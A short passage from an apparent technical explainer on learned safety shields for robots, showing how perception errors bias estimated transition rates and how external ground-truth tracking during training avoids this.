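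Obtaining the data is harder. Brorholt and colleagues' method counts transitions between true states, but an agent with unreliable perception can only count transitions between estimated ones. If a robot stands still in one of two cells and its network independently misreads 5% of its images, the robot appears to change cells in 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of steps. Collecting more data would narrow the shield's interval around 9.5%, even though the true rate is zero.

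The engineers can avoid this by recording the true position with a separate instrument, such as a laboratory tracking system, while the robot trains. The same recordings can supply labels for both models. But the shield can learn only where that instrument is available, so it can't safely keep adapting from the robot's own camera after deployment.
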